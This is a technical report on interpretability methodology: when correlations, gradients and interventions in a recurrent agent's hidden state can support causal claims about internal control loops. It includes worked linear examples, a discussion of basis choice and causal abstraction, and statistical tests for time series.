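# When activation correlations support causal claims about an agent's internal control loops

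## Recurrent agents, activation records, gradients and control loops

A recurrent agent is a program, usually a trained neural network, that acts in an environment one step at a time. Its memory is a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that it carries from each step to the next. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, can record the full hidden state while the agent runs, and they may find that two parts of it rise and fall together. This record of activity does not establish that one part drives the other, or that the two belong to a control loop that keeps something steady, because both are causal claims.

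Researchers can get two further kinds of evidence from a network. Gradients measure how much a very small change in one number would alter another. In an intervention, researchers change a number directly and let the agent continue running.

### The agent equation

One line describes how the memory changes:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t))

The index t counts time steps, and h(t) is the hidden state at step t, a vector of perhaps a hundred or a thousand numbers, each the activation of one unit. The observation o(t) is the input the agent receives from outside at that step. The function f is the update rule. Training sets the weights inside f, and in the cases considered here they stay fixed afterward. A second function, the readout, turns the hidden state (and, in some designs, the current observation) into an action a(t). The environment responds to the action, and its new condition determines the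 next observation, o(t+1).

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained agents of this form to navigate mazes on a ten-by-ten grid. The agent sees only the three-by-three window around its cell and moves up, down, left or right. Many places look alike through this window, so choosing a good move depends on information from earlier steps, which only h can carry.

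Training does not specify how the network stores information in its hidden state. Researchers usually assume that the hidden state approximates a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the conditions the environment might be in. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) argues that it need only carry the part of the belief that matters for the best action, namely how the expected future cost would change with small changes in the environment. In both cases, the numbers in the hidden state have no labels showing what they represent. A researcher may compare a single unit, a direction (a weighted sum of units) or a group of directions, and this report calls any of these a "component".

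### Covariance, correlation, Jacobian, intervention

Suppose that over four steps component A takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and component B the values 1, 3, 2, 4. Both average 2.5. To get the covariance, we multiply A's deviation from its average by B's at each step, then average the products. The products are 2.25, −0.25, −0.25 and 2.25, so the covariance is 1. It is positive because the products from the two steps where A and B are on the same side of their averages outweigh those from the two steps where they are on opposite sides.

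Covariance depends on units. Multiplying every value of B by ten raises the covariance to 10, even though the relation between the components hasn't changed. Correlation removes the dependence on units by dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations, which measure how far each component typically is from its mean. The result always lies between −1 and 1. In the example, the correlation is 0.8 with or without the factor of ten.

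Both measures are symmetric, so A correlates with B exactly as B correlates with A. Adding a lag, by pairing A's value at each step with B's value at the next, introduces an order in time and gives 0.5 in this record. Granger causality builds on this order by measuring how much one variable's past improves the prediction of another. But an order in time is not enough to show that one variable influences the other.

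The Jacobian comes from the update rule. It is the table of partial derivatives of the next hidden state with respect to the current one, and each entry, called a sensitivity, gives the effect of a very small change in one component on another. Take a network with two components:

h₁(t+1) = 0.5 h₁(t) + o(t)

h₂(t+1) = 0.3 h₁(t) + 0.9 h₂(t)

Its Jacobian has the rows (0.5, 0) and (0.3, 0.9). Raising h₁ by 0.01 raises h₂ by 0.003 one step later, but raising h₂ has no effect on h₁ because the upper-right entry is zero. So the Jacobian, unlike a correlation, can differ between the two directions.

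This toy network is linear, so its Jacobian is the same in every state. Real networks are nonlinear, and the entries of their Jacobians change with the agent's state. The review *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) describes a common remedy, which is to find a fixed point (a state that the update rule maps to itself) and treat the network as linear near it. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian there give the factors by which certain patterns of activity grow or shrink at each step. In the toy network they are 0.5 and 0.9, both below 1, so every disturbance fades.

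An intervention sets or changes a component from outside. If we add 1 to h₁ at one step and leave the observations unchanged, h₂ is 0.3 higher one step later than it would have been. This is the direct effect. Two steps after the intervention, h₂ is 0.42 higher, of which 0.27 remains from the first increase in h₂ and 0.15 comes from what remained of the increase in h₁. The differences in h₂ over all later steps sum to 6. This total effect is twenty times the direct effect, though both come from the same weight of 0.3.

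In this example, one could have predicted the intervention's effect exactly from the Jacobian, but not from the correlations alone. Two components that both copy the latest observation correlate perfectly because the observation is their common cause, yet every entry of the Jacobian is zero and pushing one does nothing to the other. The same caution applies to components that correlate with success. *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that an internal state can predict an agent's success without being causally involved in it.

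### What makes a loop a control loop

A household thermostat has all the parts of a control loop. Room temperature is the controlled variable, the dial setting is the reference, and the reference minus the measured temperature is the error. The furnace's heat is the output, and the heat that leaks outside through the walls is the disturbance. In an example from Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the air outside stays at 50°F and the dial moves from 55°F to 65°F at six in the morning. The error jumps to about ten degrees and the furnace lights. It burns until the room is slightly too warm, shuts off, and lights again when the room has cooled slightly below the setting. If it gets colder outside, the furnace runs for more of the time and the room stays near 65°F.

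The same textbook quantifies the benefit using a car's cruise control. On a 1% climb, a car with a fixed throttle slows by 5 miles per hour. If the speedometer reading corrects the throttle with a loop gain of 100 (the factor by which a signal grows on one trip round the loop), the car slows by about 0.05 miles per hour.

Feedback alone is a much weaker notion. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, which accompanies a control textbook, defines it as an interaction in which each of two or more systems influences the other. This definition doesn't require a reference or an error, so a microphone that squeals because it is too close to its own loudspeaker satisfies it. Finding feedback in a recurrent network is nearly uninformative, because the units commonly all connect to one another and almost any pair of them is on some cycle. Two components that excite each other may only be maintaining a memory.

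Stability is not enough either. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, excludes the nail that holds a plank in place: a control system draws on a source of energy to keep its variable at the reference. He also compares a controller with a ball in a bowl. Under a steady push the ball settles away from the bottom and stays there, while his controller adjusts its output until the error is gone. (The difference is partly one of degree, since the cruise control above also leaves a small error.)

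Li and colleagues found that once an agent had adapted to a maze, its hidden state repeatedly traced a closed loop, and returned to that loop after they disturbed either the hidden state or the environment. This is good evidence of stable dynamics. But a ball in a bowl also rolls back after a nudge, so the recovery does not settle whether any component of the agent measures an error and acts to reduce it.

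### Where the loop closes

One component can influence another by two paths. The internal path runs through the recurrent weights. On the environmental path, the first component affects the action, the action changes the environment, and the change shows up in a later observation. A control loop can use either path; the thermostat's loop runs through the room. An internal loop would hold some quantity in the hidden state steady, for instance by pulling a component back to a set level whenever an observation moved it away.

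Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, write both routes into one matrix. Their agent must bring a sliding mass to rest at position zero. It observes the position but not the velocity, and its action is a force. With a linear network, the environment's state x (position and velocity) and the hidden state h together follow

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B zᵀ h(t)

h(t+1) = m C A x(t) + W h(t)

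The matrix A describes how the mass moves when the agent applies no force, and B converts a force into a change of velocity. C selects the position, which is all that the agent observes. The vector z maps the hidden state to the force, m feeds the observed position into the hidden state, and W holds the recurrent weights. W is therefore the internal influence, and the two terms that link x and h make up the environmental path.

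Applying the equations twice gives W² + m zᵀ as the effect of the hidden state on itself two steps later. The first term is internal. The second is the effect that passes through the environment, where the hidden state changes the force, the force changes the position, and the position changes the hidden state. This term would remain even if every recurrent weight were zero. The Jacobian of f alone omits it, but the activation record of the running agent contains both effects.

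Training in these agents also shows that a feedback loop can exist without regulating. Ger and Barak found that in the first stage of training, the recurrent weights hardly change and the agent learns to push against the position, so it pushes left when the mass is to the right. The loop now closes through the environment and has a plausible reference, position zero, but it does not regulate. With W near zero, the relevant eigenvalues are 1 ± √(zᵀm), and because zᵀm is negative at this stage, both have magnitude greater than 1. The mass therefore overshoots by more on each swing. The recurrent part of the network comes to carry an estimate of the velocity only later, and then the eigenvalues fall below 1 in magnitude and the swings die out. This stability depends on the agent and environment together, so it could not have been determined from the network's weights alone.

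One way to cut the environmental path is to replay a recorded stream of observations to the network regardless of what it does, so any influence that remains is internal.

### More access than a neuroscientist has

Neuroscientists have long tried to infer connections from activity, with far poorer access to the networks they study. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, lists the advantages he has in studying artificial networks. He can record every unit's response to as many inputs as he likes, without noise. He knows the wiring and the strength and sign of every connection, he can silence a unit or fix its value, and colleagues elsewhere can study the same network. Two further advantages are exact gradients, which a computer can calculate by differentiating the update rule, and repeatable runs, provided that the researcher also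 fixes the random numbers that the agent and its environment use.

The roundworm *C. elegans* shows the limits of a wiring diagram. The worm has some 300 neurons, and their wiring was mapped nearly forty years ago. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while they imaged the others, and measured 23,433 pairs in 113 animals. A model built from the wiring predicted the sizes of the responses poorly, partly because of chemical signals that travel outside the synapses, which no wiring diagram includes. The responses also varied from trial to trial, sometimes in sign. Fruit flies now have complete wiring diagrams too, but Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, point out that the number of synapses does not directly give the functional strength of a connection, and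 that a diagram is a static picture of one brain.

Artificial networks present none of these obstacles, but full access to a system has not always been enough to explain it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated chip from early home computers, with all 3,510 transistors and their wiring known. They removed transistors one at a time and checked whether three video games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, which, taken at face value, would make them "Donkey Kong transistors". But they perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happens to need. The interventions were perfect and their causal results were true, but they did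 not explain how the chip works.

Similarly, researchers know everything about a network's arithmetic but still don't understand the network as a whole, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The agent with the sliding mass had 100 units and ran for 50 steps, so its Jacobians contain half a million exact sensitivities per run, none of them labeled "error" or "reference".

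There may also be more than one correct way to attach the labels. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour and that a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a component's causal relevance from its role. Showing that a change to a component changes the behaviour establishes that the component is causally relevant, but not what role it plays. The claim that one component of a control loop holds another steady is about its role, so this kind of experiment is not enough to establish it.

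The researcher has exact weights only for the network. The simulator or physical world outside it may have no usable gradient, so gradients, the researcher's best tool, may cover only the internal path. Correlations from a running agent cover both the internal path and the path through the environment, but mix them with the effects of common causes. A good control loop can also leave almost no correlation between variables that strongly affect each other. This violates the assumption of faithfulness, that causally linked variables are statistically dependent. The researcher therefore needs to know what to conclude about cause and control when the correlations and gradients agree, and when they do not.

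## Stating the causal claim and choosing the components

"A drives B" can mean anything from a delayed correlation to a working control loop, and no single observation is evidence about all of these meanings. To make the claim testable, a researcher has to specify how strong it is and which directions in the hidden state count as A and B.

### From co-fluctuation to regulation

The table orders six claims by how much a researcher must show to support them.

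| Claim | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| A and B vary together | In new runs under the same conditions, their correlation is no further from zero than chance allows |
| A predicts B | Adding A's past to the other recorded pasts does not improve predictions of B on new runs |
| A directly affects B in an update | Changing A alone, with the observation and the rest of the hidden state fixed, leaves B's next value as it was |
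| A has a total effect on B | After a change to A, with everything else free to respond, the differences in B from an unchanged run sum to zero |
| A and B form a closed cycle | Changing one of them never alters the other, at any delay |
| The cycle regulates a named variable | Disturbances push the variable as far from its reference with the cycle intact as with the cycle cut |

In the earlier toy network, h₁ feeds h₂ with a weight of 0.3. If the observations vary at random, every claim down to the total effect is true of h₁ and h₂. They do not form a closed cycle, because changing h₂ never changes h₁.

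A stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. If A raises B by 0.3 directly and lowers it by 0.3 a step later through a third component, the direct effect is real but the total effect is zero. Likewise, a missing correlation refutes only the claim that A and B vary together, since a good control loop can remove the correlation even when A affects B.

Recordings can test co-fluctuation and prediction. The other claims are about what would happen if someone changed a component. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes this division using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. A counterfactual is what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Joshi and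 colleagues think counterfactual claims about language models are mostly impossible to verify at present. Such claims are easier to verify for simulated agents. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator that produces a counterfactual by rewinding a run, changing the state at one step and continuing with the same random seed.

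They also measured how much observational and interventional results can differ. In a T-shaped maze, a reward pill lay at the left end whenever the floor was sand and at the right end whenever it was grass. When the pill was on the left, two agents each went left with probability 0.996. They then moved the pill independently of the floor. When the pill was on the left, one agent still went left with probability 0.996, but the other did so with probability 0.536, close to chance. The second agent had trained only on the two original pairings of floor and pill and was following the floor.

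### Causal words for correlations

Neuroscientists have long blurred this distinction. Functional connectivity research measures how strongly the signals from different neurons or brain regions go together. In *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*, Mehler and Kording (2018) say that one variable influences another if perturbing the first would change the second. By this definition, much of the field's vocabulary is too strong. "Connectivity" implies a connection, "flow" implies that something moves, and "Granger causality" implies a cause. Mehler and Kording suggest plainer terms, such as "correlation" and "improvement in predictive power".

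They also object to verbs such as "drive", "alter" and "promote", and partly blame journals, where authors who only describe their data risk being accused of collecting meaningless facts. One of their examples is a 2008 paper that Kording co-wrote, which credited such methods with revealing "interactions" between brain structures. The paper could have said instead that the activity of some neurons predicts that of others well.

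The wording matters because it can lead to conclusions that correlations cannot support. Some neuroscientists write about brain networks as if the brain were minimizing the length of its wiring, but two regions can be correlated without being directly wired together. Others write about stimulating one region to control the rest, which works only if the links are causal.

Mehler and Kording quantify this for N neurons that interact linearly. If a researcher has K signals, each a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, the lagged correlations among those signals leave N² − K² dimensions of the true interactions undetermined. With 100 neurons and two signals, that is 9,996 of 10,000 dimensions. A researcher studying an artificial agent can record all 100 units, but faces the same problem if they analyse only two components of the record.

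Interpretability researchers have similar habits. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 47 to 54% of cases, depending on how they counted conventional phrases, the wording could be read as stronger than the evidence. Typically, an experiment showed that changing a component changed the output, but the paper said that the component "encodes" something or that it was "the circuit". A language model rated the claims, and seven models agreed only moderately on the ratings, so the percentages are rough. They also do not mean that half the findings are wrong.

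### How the axes can make a loop

A causal claim is about particular components, and choosing different components can change whether it is true. Suppose an invertible matrix P mixes the hidden state h into new components y = Ph. If h has covariance matrix Σ, then y has covariance matrix PΣPᵀ. The Jacobian J becomes PJP⁻¹, where P⁻¹ converts a small change in y to the old components, J gives its effect after the update, and P converts the result to the new components. In general, neither transformation preserves zero entries.

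Take two components that have nothing to do with each other:

h₁(t+1) = 0.9 h₁(t) + noise

h₂(t+1) = 0.1 h₂(t) + noise

Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that y₁ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2 and y₂ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2. Substituting gives

y₁(t+1) = 0.5 y₁(t) + 0.4 y₂(t) + noise

y₂(t+1) = 0.4 y₁(t) + 0.5 y₂(t) + noise

Each component now seems to excite the other. Rotating the other way would make both couplings −0.4, and the same network would look like mutual inhibition.

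The correlations also fit the apparent loop. If the original noise terms are independent with variance 1, then h₁ has variance 5.26, h₂ has variance 1.01, and they are uncorrelated. But y₁ and y₂ have a correlation of 0.68. The same P transforms both the correlations and the gradients, so agreement between them does not protect against a misleading choice of axes.

Intervening does not help either. Raising y₁ by 1 while holding y₂ fixed does raise y₂ by 0.4 one step later. But this intervention raises h₁ by 0.71 and lowers h₂ by 0.71 at the same time. The change in h₂ fades almost at once while most of the change in h₁ remains, so y₂ rises. y₁ and y₂ do influence each other, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network contains two interacting parts.

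Changing the axes does not change the eigenvalues, which are 0.9 and 0.1 in both descriptions, or the time scales they determine. Some loops also remain under every change of axes. If the couplings between y₁ and y₂ were 0.4 and −0.4, the eigenvalues would be 0.5 ± 0.4i, and no choice of real axes could set either coupling to zero, because a real two-by-two matrix with a zero off the diagonal has real eigenvalues. By contrast, when two components in a linear system excite each other, some choice of axes always removes the coupling between them.

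Claims about whole groups of components are safer than claims about single directions. If no component of group A affects any component of group B, that remains true as long as P mixes components only within each group. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves a general version that also covers nonlinear changes of variables. Mixing across groups can even mean that an intervention no longer sets a variable to a fixed value. In the paper's example, two binary variables x₁ and x₂ become y₁, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to zero then amounts to copying y₂ into y₁.

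### Units, principal components, probes and learned features

Single units have one advantage as components, which is that the nonlinearity in most recurrent networks acts on each unit separately, so these axes are part of the network's design. The information of interest may still be spread over many units, and a unit can matter without carrying any of it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports an example from a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from other questions, or with their averages, also had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly constant and the model depended only on that constant value. A correlation analysis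 would miss such neurons because their activations hardly vary.

Principal components are the directions of greatest variance, each at right angles to the others. They make PΣPᵀ diagonal, so their same-time correlation is zero by construction on the data that defined them. This zero is not evidence about whether they influence each other, and correlations can still appear at a lag, or at the same time in new conditions. Principal components of smooth signals also tend to oscillate even if nothing in the system does. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses this result, due to the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn, and adds that a related method designed to find rotations also finds them where none exist. Hidden states often change slowly, so a circling plot of two principal components is weak evidence for a loop.

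A probe is a simple model that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity, such as a maze agent's distance from the exit, out of the hidden state. Its weights define a direction already labeled with that quantity. But an accurate probe shows only that the quantity is readable. Joshi and colleagues point out that many probes can reach the same accuracy with different directions, and that the network may use none of them.

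Researchers can also learn the directions without labels, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. The dictionary depends partly on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only those weights and in one case found just 30% of about 131,000 features in common. The features are also not basic units, since Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that features from a large dictionary often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one.

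Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with smaller dictionaries on one layer of the language model GPT-2. Most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. Those that did not recur still spanned much the same subspace each time, though their individual directions differed. This again favors claims about groups of features, but all three studies concern language models, and their figures may not hold for recurrent agents.

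Varied actions might determine the axes. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, study models that learn to predict the results of actions. Such a model can predict accurately even if its components mix the true variables, for example by a rotation. They prove that the learned components match the true variables one for one, up to order and a separate invertible rescaling of each, if actions change the dynamics in enough different ways. The theorem requires 2d + 1 suitable actions for d variables, so a maze agent with four moves could meet the condition for only one variable. It also assumes a particular training objective, so we can't conclude from it that an ordinary agent's units are the right variables.

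### When several explanations pass the same test

After choosing the components, a researcher has to say what they compute. Causal abstraction is a formal standard for this. The researcher writes down a small algorithm, such as one that subtracts a measurement from a reference to get an error and then multiplies the error by a gain. The researcher then maps each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the network's hidden state. In the usual test, the researcher runs the network on one input but replaces the part mapped to the error with its value from another input. The network's output should change exactly as the algorithm's output does after the same swap, for every pair of inputs.

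Several incompatible explanations can pass, as Méloux and colleagues found in small networks. One network, with two hidden layers of three units, had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. It contained 85 subnetworks that each performed the task perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per subnetwork. Two candidate algorithms also passed the swapping test, at 159 different placements in total. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network and fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once.

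The problem occurs in language models as well as toy networks. Yavuz took two-step questions on which language models could be made to give the intermediate answer, and tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where all 12 together changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone.

The test also depends on which maps it allows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they got a perfect score from language models with random weights, which could not do the task. The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that this is not enough. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that registers whether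 a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. A linear map can pick out a direction at 45 degrees between this neuron and the direction that makes the next verb singular or plural. Swapping values along the combined direction then makes gender appear to control the verb, though the neuron affects nothing. They found similar false features in real models, in tests of grammar and two-digit addition, so passing the test is necessary but not sufficient.

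Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation need not be unique as long as it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to steer an agent. It is less reasonable for a claim that a certain component measures the error, because rival explanations that give the same predictions on the tested inputs may give different ones for the next disturbance. The claim need not exclude every rival, but it should be clear which ones it excludes.

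### A template for a testable claim

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want papers that make causal claims to list the assumptions behind them, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section on such assumptions. (They report the same for a further 30, but the raters there saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where no such section could appear.)

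For a recurrent agent, a testable claim should specify the components, the direction of influence, the time scale, the path, the operating conditions and the predicted result of an intervention. The time scale matters because a total effect can be many times the direct one, as in the toy network. The path matters because an agent can store information in its surroundings, for instance through its own position, and Déletang and colleagues note that only an intervention can distinguish this from internal memory. Operating conditions matter because pooling data across them can reverse a relation. In an example from Mehler and Kording, neuron A excites neuron B, but their overall correlation is negative because one brain state makes A active and B quiet while another does the opposite.

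The table applies the template to the agent that brings a sliding mass to rest. The claim is that the agent's internal estimate of velocity damps the swings.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Components | v, the direction that best predicts the mass's velocity in a linear regression on separate runs; x, the position of the mass |
| Direction | From v to x |
| Time scale | From the next step to the end of a 50-step run |
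| Path | Environmental, through the force |
| Operating conditions | Fully trained weights; starting positions within the range used in training |
| Predicted result | With v held at its average, the swings grow; with an unrelated direction held at its average, they die out as usual |

The prediction comes from the early stage of training, when the agent had no estimate of velocity and its swings grew. If the swings still die out with v held constant, the damping does not depend on v, even if v predicts the velocity well. The intervention sets v to its average rather than zero because, as with Yavuz's 12 neurons, zeroing a component may only remove a constant that the network needs.

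## Measuring co-fluctuations and what they can determine

Correlations are the easiest evidence to gather about an agent, since they require only its activation record. They are also easy to measure incorrectly, and even perfect measurements leave much about the agent undetermined. In a linear network, same-time correlations provide only about half as many equations as there are unknown couplings, and they can fail to show a strong feedback loop at all.

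### Recording and centering

The episodes should match the operating conditions in the claim. At every step the researcher saves the whole hidden state, the observation and the action, along with the episode's random seed. Saving only the two components of interest could leave out a common cause of both.

Episodes are not always independent samples. The maze agents that Li and colleagues trained played several episodes in a row in the same maze and kept their hidden state throughout. Runs are independent when each uses a separately drawn maze and starts with a fresh hidden state. Within a run, the early episodes, when the agent is still exploring, also differ from the later ones, when it has settled on a route, so the researcher should treat the two groups separately.

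Next come the means and trends. Suppose that h₁ rises steadily through every episode because it tracks elapsed time, and h₂ rises because it tracks progress toward the exit. If the rise makes up four fifths of each component's variance and the rest is independent noise, the two correlate at 0.8 even if neither affects the other. Subtracting each component's overall mean leaves the rise in place. To remove it, the researcher subtracts the average over episodes at each step, written h̄(t), and then computes

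C(k) = average of [h₁(t) − h̄₁(t)] × [h₂(t+k) − h̄₂(t+k)]

over all episodes and steps. C(0) is the same-time covariance, C(1) pairs h₁ with the next value of h₂, and C(−1) pairs it with the previous one.

This subtraction can remove too little or too much. If the agent is in a corridor at step 20 of one episode and at the exit at step 20 of another, the average mixes the two situations and part of the trend remains after subtraction. Aligning episodes by an event, such as reaching a junction, may work better. The subtraction removes too much if h₁ drives h₂ in the same way in every episode, because that influence is part of the average and disappears from C. The covariance is therefore worth computing both with and without the subtraction.

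### Dependent samples and fair baselines

Hidden states often change slowly, so each step largely repeats the one before, and a thousand steps contain far less information than a thousand independent samples. A common correction, which *Seasonally-reversed trends in the subtropical Northwestern Pacific linked to asymmetric AMO influences* applies to ocean records, gives the effective degrees of freedom as

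N(1 − r₁r₂)/(1 + r₁r₂) − 2

where N is the number of steps and r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each series with itself one step later. If both are 0.9, a thousand steps provide only 103 degrees of freedom. Two unrelated components will then typically show a chance correlation of about 0.1, when the naive calculation would lead one to expect 0.03. Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*, find that tests which ignore this problem both report false links and miss real ones, and that Granger causality tests share the fault.

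The formula is an approximation, so researchers often build a baseline from the data instead. Shuffling the time steps of one component gives a misleading baseline because it destroys the slow changes. The shuffled correlations then come out too small, and the real one looks significant when it isn't, as Yuan and Shou (2024) explain in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*.

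Another option is to shift one series in time and wrap its end around to its beginning, which preserves its slow changes. But a small shift hardly alters a slow signal. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) warns that baselines made with small shifts stay partly aligned with the original, and that brain recordings shorter than a few minutes don't allow enough large shifts. A 50-step episode also allows too few.

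Yuan and Shou's own test avoids the wrapping. The researcher cuts r steps from each end of one series and slides the other past it, from r steps early to r steps late. The researcher then counts the positions at which the correlation is at least as large as at the true alignment, including the true alignment, and divides the count by r + 1. If the result is 0.05 or less, the researcher rejects independence at the 5% level. Dividing by 2r + 1, the number of positions, could double the intended false positive rate, because neighboring positions give nearly the same correlation.

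Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, independently arrived at an equivalent test and tried it on pairs of unrelated series, each of which jumped to a random state with probability 0.1 per step. A standard test that treats the steps as independent usually found a relation. The shift test, with r = 19, found a relation in 10 of 1,000 simulations. When the two series shared some of their jumps, the shift test detected the relation in 869 of 1,000 simulations.

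The guarantee holds only if at least one of the series is stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change over time. Series recorded over an episode that begins with a reset and ends at a goal are not stationary. A simpler baseline for simulated agents is to pair h₁ from one run with h₂ from another, which Yuan and Shou also recommend when independent trials are available. This preserves how slowly each component changes and how it typically develops over an episode, and removes only what the two share within a run. A correlation that exceeds this baseline is real dependence, but it may still come from a common cause.

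### Where the variation comes from

Neurons are noisy, so two of them can vary together even when the stimulus is the same each time. An artificial agent's update rule usually contains no noise. If two runs begin in the same hidden state and receive the same observations, their hidden states are identical at every step, so the variance across runs is zero and the correlation between any two units is undefined.

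All variation across runs must therefore come from other sources. Observations may differ because the maze differs or the environment is random, and the starting hidden states may also differ. Some agents sample their actions from a probability distribution, and different actions lead to different later observations. In a simulator, the researcher can vary one of these sources while holding the others fixed to find out which ones a given correlation depends on.

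Activations also vary over time within a single run. Li and colleagues returned each agent to the start whenever it reached the goal, so once an agent had settled on a route, it received nearly the same observations over and over, and its hidden state traced a closed loop in step with them. Two components that follow sine waves of the same period have a correlation equal to the cosine of their phase difference. The correlation is 1 if they peak together, 0 if they peak a quarter of a cycle apart and −1 if they peak half a cycle apart. A strong correlation here may show only that both components follow the same rhythm.

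### Shared observations

Two components that receive the same observation will usually correlate. Take

h₁(t+1) = 0.5 h₁(t) + o(t)

h₂(t+1) = 0.9 h₂(t) + o(t)

where the observations are independent from step to step and have variance 1. Neither component affects the other. The variances are 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33 and 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, the covariance is 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.82, and the correlation is 0.69.

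Conditioning on the latest observation, for instance by comparing only steps at which the agent saw the same thing, does not reduce the correlation here. With o(t) fixed, the remaining variation is 0.5 h₁(t) in one component and 0.9 h₂(t) in the other, and these also correlate at 0.69 because rescaling does not change a correlation. Conditioning on the last ten observations also leaves it at 0.69, because both components still retain the effects of older ones. Conditioning on the starting state and every observation since then removes the shared input, but it also removes all other variation. Conditioning on the latest observation is enough only if the components keep no memory of earlier ones.

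Neuroscientists make a similar separation. *Visual information is broadcast among cortical areas in discrete channels* repeatedly showed animals 72 moving striped patterns. The correlation between two neurons' average responses to these patterns is their signal correlation, and the correlation between what remains after subtracting the averages is their noise correlation. Common causes can also contribute to noise correlations, although these are often taken as better evidence of a connection. In recordings from mouse auditory cortex, *Interpretation of correlated neural variability from models of feed-forward and recurrent circuits* found that pairs with high noise correlations also tended to have high signal correlations. In a deterministic agent, what remains after subtracting the averages comes from differences in history, because the network has no noise of its own.

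Replaying a fixed stream of observations is more effective. The researcher starts the network from many different hidden states, gives every run the same stream, and computes the covariance across runs at each step. The observations no longer differ between runs, so in a linear network they cannot contribute to the covariance, though in a nonlinear one they still influence how strongly the components affect each other. The comparison must be across runs because the observations still vary from step to step within a run, so a correlation over time would again be 0.69.

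The starting states also matter, because states taken from earlier episodes retain the old correlation. If the researcher instead draws the two components independently, h₁ and h₂ in the example stay uncorrelated throughout the replay. Adding a link of 0.3 from h₁ to h₂ would produce a correlation of 0.32 after one step, starting from equal variances. A correlation that appears after independent starts is much stronger evidence than an ordinary correlation, but only because setting the starting states independently is already an intervention.

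Replay can't test a claim about the environmental path, such as the one about the sliding-mass agent. It can also put the network in situations that would never arise in normal running, where its actions no longer fit the observations it receives. Li and colleagues replayed observations to networks started from 100,000 random hidden states and kept only the loops whose actions would have produced the same observations again.

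### The covariance equation

To see what correlations could determine with unlimited data, take a network that is linear, or close enough to a fixed point to be treated as linear:

h(t+1) = A h(t) + ε(t)

The matrix A contains the couplings and is the Jacobian of the update. The noise ε(t) is whatever is new at each step, such as the unpredictable part of the observations or random numbers the researcher adds. It has mean zero and covariance matrix Q. If an observation reaches several components at once, Q has nonzero off-diagonal entries.

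Let Σ be the covariance matrix of h(t), which also has mean zero. The covariance matrix of h(t+1) is the average of h(t+1) times its own transpose:

average of [A h(t) + ε(t)] [A h(t) + ε(t)]ᵀ

Multiplying out gives four terms. The two that combine h(t) with ε(t) average to zero because the noise is independent of the current state. The other two are AΣAᵀ and Q. If the network has run long enough for its statistics to stop changing, h(t+1) has the same covariance matrix as h(t), so

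Σ = AΣAᵀ + Q

This is the discrete Lyapunov equation. The independence it assumes fails when a running agent's actions affect its later observations, unless A also includes the environment's variables, as in Ger and Barak's equations for the sliding mass.

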